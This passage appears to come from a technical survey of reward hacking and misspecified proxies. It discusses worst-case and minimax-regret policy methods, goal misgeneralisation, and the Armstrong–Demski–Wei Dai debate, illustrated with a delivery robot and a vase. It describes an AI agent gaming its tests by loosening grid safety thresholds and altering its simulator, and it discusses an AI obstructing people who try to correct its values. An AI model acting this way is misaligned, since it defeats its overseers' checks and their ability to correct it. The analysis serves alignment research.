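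Both methods estimate L by training a second network, the discriminator, to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that, with the original code for the χ² penalty, the discriminator's loss stayed at about 1.4 in the traffic environment. A network that could not tell the two apart would have a loss of 2 log 2, or 1.39. They trained the discriminator much longer, which reduced its loss to about 0.2 and the policy's time in unseen pairs from 0.038% to 0.018%. The max-min policy spent no measurable time in unseen pairs.

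In the pandemic and insulin environments, the discriminator flagged no unseen pairs for any policy. Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed rare events, and they leave better detection to future work. Their bound on the estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained every policy on the proxy alone, using the same five environments with five training runs each. The worst-case columns below use the standardised scale, on which the reference policy scores 0, and exclude trajectories that contain unseen pairs.

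| Environment | True reward: reference | True reward: χ² penalty | True reward: max-min | Worst case: χ² penalty | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

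The max-min policy had the better worst case in every environment, but it earned less true reward than the χ² penalty in three of the five. Part of its worst-case advantage came from the discriminator. With the longer training, the χ² penalty's worst case improved to −8.8 for insulin and −1.1 for tomatoes, and the tomato figure is better than the max-min policy's.

Every worst case in the table is negative, while a policy that copied the reference would score 0. The training therefore did not find the best max-min policy, and the designer would have done better on this objective by keeping the reference policy. The bound did not certify an improvement in any of the five environments, although the max-min policy's true reward improved in all of them.

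The linear version did better on this count. Liu and colleagues tested it on traffic and the pandemic, where the reward has several features. Against the worst weights on the proxy's features, it scored 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, so it beat the reference under every reward of that form. But the true rewards do not have that form, because the traffic proxy uses speed where the true reward uses commuting time, and the pandemic proxy omits political cost. Against the worst weights on the true reward's features, the linear version's scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17, while the general max-min policy's scores stayed at −0.06 and −1.11.

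The worst weights can help a designer diagnose a proxy. For the linear version's pandemic policy, the adversary put a weight of 0.97 on political cost, far more than on any other feature. For the general max-min policy, it put no weight on political cost because that policy never incurred any. The diagnosis is limited to listed features, and the adversary could use political cost only after the experimenters had added it to the list.

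### Choosing the correlation

The designer has to supply ρ, which depends on the unknown true reward. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one whose policy performed best in the worst case. They chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for insulin, and 0.4 for both tomatoes and the language model.

The choice of ρ matters a great deal. Of the nine values, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a traffic policy with a higher true reward than the reference policy, and only 0.7 to 0.9 did so in the pandemic and insulin environments. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when nothing is known about ρ, because values around 0.3 to 0.4 were the most robust for traffic and tomatoes. Following that advice would have produced policies much worse than the reference in the pandemic and insulin environments.

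Their selection rule needs no access to the true reward, an advantage over tuning by true performance. But it compares worst cases over different feasible sets. Assuming a higher correlation ρ leaves the adversary less freedom, so any policy with a positive proxy gain looks safer. For insulin, the rule selected ρ = 0.9, but ρ = 0.8 gave a better true reward, −33.3 thousand instead of −48.2 thousand.

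A designer who can find the true reward of some sampled pairs could estimate ρ directly. With 100 independent pairs and a sample correlation of 0.5, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.63, and a cautious designer would use the lower end. Liu and colleagues also propose, but have not tested, a minimax-regret rule over ρ. For each value of ρ, a policy's regret would be the gap between its worst-case value and the best worst-case value that any policy could achieve.

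### Disagreement as a warning sign

Reward-model ensembles, which score a response cautiously when several models give it different scores, do not need a value for ρ. Liu and colleagues compared one with their method on the language model. Policies trained with the ensemble had the highest proxy score of any method, at −0.17, compared with −0.21 for max-min and −0.29 for the reference. But they had the smallest gain in true reward over the reference, at 0.15, compared with 0.35 for max-min and 0.54 for the χ² penalty. Their worst-case reward was also lower than the max-min policy's. The comparison covers only one task and a small language model, but the result is consistent with the conclusion of *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

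*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) adds a second source of uncertainty. Its algorithm gives a reward less weight when an ensemble of networks disagrees about the action's long-term value or when several annotators disagree about its reward. Singha proves that learning with these discounts still converges to a single solution, and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in grid worlds than with standard methods. Safety violations stayed near zero with 10% to 30% noise added to the annotations.

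The method assumes that the proxy's expected error is small wherever both kinds of disagreement are small. This is doubtful when the proxy omits something, because the value networks all learn from the same reward signal and the method treats the annotations as noisy samples of the proxy, not of the true reward. The experiments used three synthetic annotators. If the delivery robot's proxy has no term for terrain, every network and annotator can assign the short route a value of 6, and the method then applies no discount. The χ² penalty would still apply, because it depends on how rarely the controller took that route, not on estimates of the route's value. It would also apply if the ground were harmless, so the robot would give up a good shortcut.

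### Worst-case value or regret

None of the methods that Laidlaw and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Singha tested minimises regret over the designer's possible utilities.

| Method | What it optimises | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| χ² penalty | A lower bound on the worst-case gain | Reference policy |
| Max-min, general or linear | The worst-case gain | Reference policy |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | The worst-case value | None |
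| Discounts for disagreement | A value that gives doubtful rewards less weight | None |
| Proposed rule for unknown ρ | The maximum regret in worst-case value | Best policy for each ρ |

In the robot example, a policy that minimised maximum regret over the two rewards with a correlation of 0.48 would take the short route on 60% of trips, compared with 5.7% for the max-min policy. Its maximum regret would be 4.8, against 11.5 for max-min, because it would give up less reward if the short route were worth 13.0. But under the true utility the minimax-regret policy would be worth −2.8, which is below the controller's 0.94, so it would be reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. A designer who mainly wants to avoid making things worse should prefer max-min. Minimax regret suits a designer who also cares about missed gains and trusts the feasible set enough to act on its best cases.

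### Minimax regret over training levels

Minimax regret has been used more with neural policies when the designer knows the reward but not the situations the agent will face. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, uses the example of a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. In almost all the training mazes, or levels, the cheese is in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner, even though nobody wrote that goal into the reward. It then does well in training but ignores cheese placed anywhere else. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in new situations but behaves as if it had a different goal.

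A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the wrong goal falls short of the best true return by more than a constant C. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the true one, so training there cannot correct the mistake. When C is above zero, a level can be neither, because some policies that are best for the wrong goal may fall short of the best true return, but none by more than C. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that neither training nor deployment includes such levels.

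The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, training can stop at a policy that follows the wrong goal everywhere. For example, if ε and the share are both 1%, this policy loses nothing on 99% of levels and at most 1 on each of the rest, so its average loss is at most 0.01. If C is 0.8 and every level in deployment is distinguishing, it can then lose more than 0.8 on average. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often it will.

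In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels on which the policy has the most regret. By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret is also within ε of the best average return on any distribution of the same levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level, and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so at most ε on average. If the adversary is imperfect, the bound grows in proportion to its shortfall.

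This result does not hold when the designer is unsure of w, because the robot cannot see w and so canntake a different route for each value. The robot's smallest achievable maximum regret in case A is 8/3, not zero. The same problem arises in the mazes if the mouse cannot see the whole level, and the bound must then include the regret that no policy could avoid.

Regret is also a better objective for the adversary than low value. An adversary that minimises value can choose mazes in which no policy could earn much, and the mouse learns nothing about its goal from these. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against such an adversary can still lead to goal misgeneralisation.

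The experiments used three grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the mouse needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal when the cheese was usually in the corner, and about 1% when it was usually on a dish. The mouse also needed about 10% in a third task, where it collected keys to open chests. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner task at 1%, and some did so at lower shares.

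These methods store high-regret levels and train on them repeatedly. Prioritised level replay, the simpler method, can store only levels it has already drawn from the training distribution. ACCEL also makes random edits to stored levels. The strongest combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible return, was robust in every task whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero. At a share of zero, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create such levels.

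Outside simple mazes, nobody can calculate the best return exactly, so the practical version estimates regret as the highest return the agent has ever had on a level minus its latest average return. In the keys task, this estimate made ACCEL perform worse than ordinary training. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely earned a high return there by luck, and the algorithm underestimated the agent's regret.

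The theorem and the experiments both assume a reliable reward in the distinguishing levels, but a designer who is unsure of their own utility lacks one. If the designer has written w = 0, a robot that crosses fragile ground has a computed regret of zero, so the search for high-regret levels misses the maps where the robot does the most harm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases and suggest that future methods treat the true goal as underspecified there.

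## Whether robustness stops the agent exploiting omissions

Minimax-regret training assumes a reliable reward in the rare levels, and planning with a feasible set makes a similar assumption about features. A designer who forgot fragile ground when writing the proxy is still protected if some candidate utility penalises it, but otherwise the same decision rule can steer the robot towards that ground.

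### Uncertain weights and missing features

An omission can be an uncertain weight or a missing feature. An uncertain weight, such as w in case A, belongs to a feature that the candidates represent. The proxy may have w = 0, but the feasible set also contains w = −6, and the robot plans for both. A missing feature has no term in any candidate, so every candidate in effect gives it a weight of zero.

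Suppose case A has a fourth route, which takes 5 steps and avoids the unfamiliar ground but runs over a vase. The designer has not listed the vase, so the route is worth 10 − 5 = 5 under every candidate. If the designer lists it, with a weight v between −20 and 0, the route is worth 5 + v.

| Option | Value | Maximum regret, vase missing | Maximum regret, vase listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6 + 2w | 11 | 11 |
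| Long route | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Vase route | 5 + v | 1 | 21 |
| Staying put | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A robot that optimises the literal proxy takes the short route and breaks nothing. If the vase is omitted from the utilities considered, a robot that minimises maximum regret without randomising takes the vase route, with a computed maximum regret of 1. But if the vase is worth 20, that route is worth −15, and the true regret is 17 if the ground is fragile and 21 if it is harmless. Randomising hardly helps, because the best mixture still takes the vase route on 11 trips in 12.

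This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy, except that doubt about the terrain diverts the robot instead of a ban. The literal robot was lucky, and would have broken a vase on the short route. But the example shows that hedging against one hazard can push a robot into another.

Asking questions would not have exposed the problem, because all the candidates agree about the vase route and only questions about w could reduce the computed regret. Liu and colleagues' pandemic policy failed similarly once political cost was on the list. The Lavaland robot avoided lava only because some candidate rewards penalised its readings.

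In this example, listing the vase matters much more than getting its weight right. Once the designer lists it, the robot returns to the long route. The maximum regret of the vase route is 1 plus the largest possible penalty for the vase, so any lower limit below −3 leads to the same choice as −20.

### How wrong the certificate can be

A feasible set that lacks the true utility may still contain something close to it. Let r* be the true utility, and suppose that one candidate r gives every policy a value within e of its true value. Let f be the policy the robot follows and h the best policy under r*. Replacing true values with values under r changes each by at most e, so

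r* · h − r* · f ≤ (r · h + e) − (r · f − e) = r · h − r · f + 2e

The difference r · h − r · f is at most the regret of f under r, which is at most the certified maximum regret. The true regret is therefore at most the certified maximum regret plus 2e.

The same candidate has to be close for all policies. If one candidate matched h and another matched f, the two values would come from different utilities, and the certificate does not limit the difference between them.

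In the vase example, take the case where the ground is harmless. The candidate w = 0 overrates the vase route by 20 and values everything else correctly, so e = 20 and the bound is 41. Adding a constant to a candidate does not change regret, so we can tighten the bound by subtracting 10 from every value under w = 0. Each value is then off by exactly 10, which gives e = 10 and a bound of 1 + 20 = 21. This equals the true regret, so no general bound of this form could be tighter.

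The designer cannot calculate e without knowing the true utility, but may be able to bound it in other ways. If the robot works in a storeroom where the things it could break on a trip are worth at most 2 in total, the same shift gives e = 1 and a true regret of at most 3. In a museum, where the robot could break far more valuable things, the bound on e would be so large that the certificate would guarantee very little.

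### Uncertainty in both directions

Listing the vase helped because the designer knew that breaking it could only be bad. If an outcome could be as good as it could be bad, listing it may change nothing, even if the range of possible values is very wide.

Consider two options, f and h, and a feasible set that is symmetric about a central reward c, meaning that whenever c + x is in the set, so is c − x. Let d be the advantage of f over h under c. Under c + x, the advantage is d + x · (f − h), since value is linear in the reward. Let m be the largest value of x · (f − h) over the set. By symmetry the smallest is −m, so the advantage of f ranges from d − m to d + m. The maximum regrets are then

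MR(f) = max(0, m − d) and MR(h) = max(0, m + d)

If d is positive, f has the smaller maximum regret, and if d is negative, h does. Without randomisation, an agent that minimises maximum regret therefore chooses the option that is best under the central reward, however large m is.

For example, suppose the robot has only the short and long routes, and the designer who wrote w = 0 now thinks the ground could be good or bad, with w anywhere from −6 to 6. The short route has a maximum regret of 8 and the long route 16, so the robot takes the short route, as it would have under the proxy.

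The proof covers only two options. With three, the rule may prefer a middle route that no fixed weight induces, which is also how a fixed penalty that works on one map can fail on the next. But symmetric doubt remains a problem. If breaking the vase in the four-option example could be worth anything from −20 to 20, the vase route has a maximum regret of 21, against 23 for the long route, so the robot breaks the vase. Protecting the vase requires some reason to think that disturbing things is usually harmful.

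### Treating a prohibition as an example

A prohibition can supply such a reason. Armstrong (2019) argues in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* that an AI system should treat "avoid X" as evidence about what else its designers would want it to avoid. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Armstrong gives the example of a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag, with a penalty of 1 per turn. The designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, so the robot steers around the baby and crushes vases instead. Armstrong compares this to an image classifier that labels as "dog" only images almost identical to its training photos. Real classifiers generalize from the photos to a broader concept, and he wants the robot to generalize from the baby to other things worth protecting.

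In the next version, the grid contains six types of object of unknown value. From hand-labelled examples, the robot infers that people value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as a baby. Its best path takes 9 turns and crushes two objects, for an expected reward of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.33.

People may underestimate how many things they care about, so Armstrong adds a correction. Suppose in hindsight they value one object in three. They start with an estimate of one in twelve, raise it to one in nine after the robot has crushed too much, and then settle on one in six. The robot can see that every estimate has been too low and move directly to one in three. Crushing an unknown object then carries an expected loss of 3.33 instead of 1.67, and the robot risks crushing only one. If it learned that people valued still more objects, or valued some more highly, it would take the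 longest and safest route.

The same estimates would affect the delivery robot's choice of route. Suppose it maximises expected value, with a mean of −3 for w and a penalty of 20 for breaking any object that turns out to matter. The short route is worth 0 and the long route 2. The vase route is worth 3.33 if one object in twelve matters and 2.78 if one in nine does, so the robot breaks the vase in both cases. If one in six matters, the vase route is worth 1.67 and the robot takes the long route.

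An agent might not learn much about other prohibitions from being given one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a coding agent that manages an energy grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for code that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and alters the simulator to keep its code passing. Designers can patch any such failure once they find it, but the paper argues that there are too many to list in advance.

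Its main theorem assumes that the reward of each outcome is independent of the others, which rules out learning from examples. A second theorem assumes that the agent generalises perfectly within known groups of outcomes. The paper argues that a safe proxy would still need a prohibitive amount of information, because whole groups may be unattainable and the designer would have to specify many alternatives. But the groups are still independent of one another, so if babies and vases are in different groups, a penalty for crushing babies is no evidence about vases. Armstrong's method depends on such connections. Human values surely have some, though nobody has measured whether they have enough for his method to work.

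### Wei Dai's objections

Armstrong published his argument on LessWrong, an online forum, where another contributor, Wei Dai, asked what would happen if the designers were overconfident in what they encoded. Suppose a certain kind of computation is terrible, but the designers gave it a value of 0 with no uncertainty. The AI would then be certain that the computation was neutral, and Wei Dai asked how it could work out that the designers were wrong.

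This is the same problem as the missing vase. Under Bayes' rule, a probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever the evidence. Armstrong replied that this part of his proposal was "more aspirational" and underdeveloped, and that his main point was that designers could defeat Goodhart's law in certain circumstances. His correction for overconfidence works in the grid because the robot already has a number for the share of objects that matter and can raise it. He acknowledges that people may care about an object only as part of a pair, or only about having at least one of each type, and that the AI's model must be rich enough to include such preferences. He also acknowledges that some human uncertainty might not fit in the model.

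Wei Dai also asked whether the AI would ever resolve its uncertainty. If not, it might devote vast resources to values that people could have had but do not, an astronomical loss by their real values. Armstrong answered that the vagueness would never fully go away. He preferred the word "fuzziness", because even complete knowledge of the universe and of human brains would not settle where some concepts end. He was willing to accept a known loss to avoid the likely failure of maximising the wrong thing, especially since he believes that extra resources add less and less to what people value.

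Wei Dai argued that this made safety depend mainly on people's ability to correct the AI. They could limit the waste if they could shut it down before it had used up too much. Without that control, the AI might even obstruct people who were trying to clarify their own values, because their values would then diverge from its own and they would want to change it. Armstrong had said earlier in the exchange that he wanted an agent that behaved tolerably and avoided maximising a narrow goal, and that he was not trying to make it correctable. He was pursuing other ways to work out what people actually value.

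The objection about waste depends on the scale of the task. A delivery robot that goes the long way round a worthless vase loses 3 or 4 units per trip, and its owner can switch it off. Wei Dai had in mind an AI with much of the universe's resources, which would waste some of them forever if it never stopped hedging. His point about certainty applies to both the robot and the AI.

### Demski's response

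Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, responded to Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He asks why it should be safe to optimise a weighted average of several utility functions if it is dangerous to optimise a single one that is not quite right. The average is also not quite right, and although it may withstand more optimisation before it fails, he sees this as a difference of degree.

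Demski argues that even if the true utility is among the candidates, it needs a weight above one half to be guaranteed any consideration. Suppose every candidate scores options from 0 to 1, and the true one has a weight of 0.4. An option worth 0 under the true utility and 1 under all the others has a weighted average of 0.6. The reverse option averages 0.4, so the agent picks the first and gives up everything the designer values.

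Minimax regret does a little better here. With n candidates on this scale, the agent could pick one at random and follow its best policy, which gives an expected score of at least 1/n under every candidate. The largest regret is then at most 1 − 1/n. A minimax-regret policy's largest regret is no higher, so it also scores at least 1/n under every candidate. This guarantee shrinks as candidates are added, from half the maximum score with two candidates to a thousandth of it with a thousand.

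Demski objects more broadly to realizability, the assumption that one of the candidates is exactly right. He doubts that people have a single true utility function, or that an AI's list would contain it if they did. He puts more trust in calibration, correcting estimates that have proved systematically wrong. For example, if options rated above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated system lowers such ratings. But it needs experience to do so, and it has rarely tried the extreme options that cause most concern. He also suggests limiting how hard the system optimises, by having it choose at random from a range of good options instead of always taking the best.

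Armstrong gave three answers. First, he was defining human preferences by a procedure for constructing them, so a large enough set would contain the right answer by definition. Second, the AI need not foresee every future problem, only recognise each one as a problem when it arises. Third, the AI can sacrifice one candidate utility function for the others only if that function is roughly linear in resources. If a function falls steeply when some key variable is lost, the average falls steeply too, so the AI has a strong reason to protect that variable. Demski agreed that further assumptions were needed but was not sure he wanted to make them about resources.

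A commenter on Demski's essay proposed a weaker requirement than realizability. The true utility need not be in the set if, for every plan it rules out, some candidate rules out that plan too. Demski thought it might be possible to formalise this. The vase example shows how it could work under minimax regret. If the designer lists the vase with a weight from −4 to 0 and the true weight is −20, every candidate is badly wrong. But the vase route has a maximum regret of 5, so the robot takes the long route, and its true regret is at most 4. The error bound allows much more regret because it does not depend on whether the robot goes near the vase.

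The reader also expected the AI to ask for clarification whenever any plausible utility strongly disapproved of a plan. Demski replied that asking has drawbacks too, and that eventually the AI will be left with candidate utilities that no available evidence can distinguish, and will optimise hard over whatever mixture remains. The *AISC team report* (2023), which builds on his essay, holds that an ideal distribution over goals would avoid Goodhart's law as far as the agent's knowledge allowed, but that specifying and updating one is intractable in practice.

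### When neglecting a candidate is the right choice

Some behaviour that looks like exploitation may be the best response to the uncertainty. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, describes a robot that starts on a central square, with one square to its left and one to its right. The true reward is either 1 for each turn on the left square or 1 for each turn on the right. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left reward and 49.9% to the right, and it cannot learn more. To maximise expected reward, it goes left and stays there forever.

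Someone who cares only about the right square would agree in advance to a rule that backs the more probable reward, even though it seems wrong for a difference of 0.2 percentage points to make the right-hand reward irrelevant. Suppose they have to choose the robot's rule before learning which reward will be more probable, and both are equally likely to be. Backing the more probable reward gives them an even chance of getting the maximum, or half the maximum on average. If the robot alternated between the two squares instead, it would spend half its turns in the centre, and each reward would get only a quarter of the maximum. They may still regret agreeing to the rule later.

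Minimax regret does not use the two probabilities, so under it the robot would toss a fair coin. Each reward then gets half on average, whichever the robot thought more probable.

Armstrong's argument depends on conditions that designers often cannot meet. The true reward must be as probable as the other candidates, but a learning system that favours simple hypotheses tends to give a complicated true reward a low probability. The true reward may even be missing from the list, which he considers probably the most important problem in this area. The rewards must also be on comparable scales, or the robot will favour whichever is easiest to increase. Finally, the candidates must include any diminishing returns. If the reward for the nth turn on a square falls very slowly, as 1/(log n + 1), the best policy keeps returning to both squares.

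The outcome also depends on the map. Armstrong adds a square worth 0.7 per turn under the left reward and 0.5 under the right. The robot goes there, because the average of about 0.6 beats the 0.501 from staying left. It would also go to a square worth 1.5 under the left reward and −0.1 under the right, and the right reward would then end up lower than if the robot had ignored it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the argument assumes the robot cannot learn about the true reward. If it can, optimising the most likely reward or the average is almost always a worse plan.

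### Optimising a partial list

Leaving something off the list can cause severe damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes. The designer wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot's proxy includes fewer than L attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

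Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could improve its score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute.

The argument extends to a feasible set. Suppose an attribute is above its minimum and no candidate mentions it. The robot can lower it and use the resources to raise all the mentioned attributes a little. The new state has higher utility and therefore lower regret under every candidate, so its maximum regret is also lower. A robot that minimises maximum regret therefore drives the attribute to its minimum, as does one that maximises worst-case or average utility. Adding candidates changes this only if one of them mentions the attribute.

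Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers want advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so true utility is highest at 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, true utility rose at first, because revenue and engagement are both valuable, and later fell below its starting level. The same happened for every pair of attributes.

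The loss can be much larger in other cases. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which any incomplete proxy eventually makes the designer arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall very low. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition. As the robot increases an attribute in the proxy, each further unit adds less to the true utility, until the gain is smaller than the loss from the omitted attributes.

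Diminishing returns therefore help or harm depending on whether the robot's list of candidates includes the neglected value. In Armstrong's examples they protect the value, because the list includes it and losing the last of it would greatly reduce utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves the value out of the robot's objective, so diminishing returns make things worse.

One of their remedies is to have the robot keep every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility, but the robot must avoid changing a large and unknown set of things. Another is to have the designer revise the proxy regularly, listing whatever currently matters most per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. It also assumes the designer can see when an unlisted attribute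 has begun to matter, as a person watching the robot approach the vase might.

### The price of a wide set

A designer who fears missing features might try to cover them all with a very wide set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under maximin, if the robot might destroy any amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one, switching it off at once gives the best worst case, a gain of zero.

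Minimax regret is less extreme, but it can also make the robot stay put. Suppose that in the four-option example the designer thinks each route might damage something, and gives each its own extra penalty of between 0 and 20. The maximum regrets become 31 for the short route, 24 for the long route, 21 for the vase route and 6 for staying put. The robot therefore stays put unless the delivery is worth more than 25, in which case it takes the vase route. Adding the same uncertainty to every route does not protect the vase, because nothing distinguishes the vase from whatever the robot might damage on the other routes.

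In the later post *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues for averaging over candidates instead of taking the worst. He accepts that no function of world GDP and human survival would make an AI care about human happiness, so a missing variable is a problem under either rule. If the variables are known and only their importance is uncertain, he thinks an average usually handles the trade-offs better. Suppose a trillion trillion variables might be vital but only one is. Under a worst-case rule, the AI must never risk any of them, and if one is already in a bad state, the AI would sacrifice almost any value elsewhere for a tiny chance of improving it.

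That last problem mainly affects maximin. Under minimax regret, a loss that no policy can avoid cancels out, and a tiny chance of improvement adds only a tiny amount to the regret. But the drawbacks of guarding against a trillion trillion possibilities apply to both rules.

Armstrong also argues that any good reason for using the worst case is itself information, which the designer can include in the average. A reader replied with the example of a vehicle that has to cross a field where an opponent has laid mines. If nobody can predict where the mines are, the driver has to consider the worst arrangement, because the opponent was aiming for it. An agent that searches hard for high scores under a flawed reward can find the flaws almost as reliably as an opponent would, even though the vase example involves no opponent.

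A wide set does less harm if the designer can narrow it later. With the vase on the list, the robot takes the long route, which loses at least 3 per trip if the vase is worthless. But because the vase is listed, the robot can ask whether it matters. If the designer says no, the robot can take the vase route with a maximum regret of 1. The calculation gave the same figure before the vase was listed, but now it is correct because the designer has confirmed that the vase doesn't matter.
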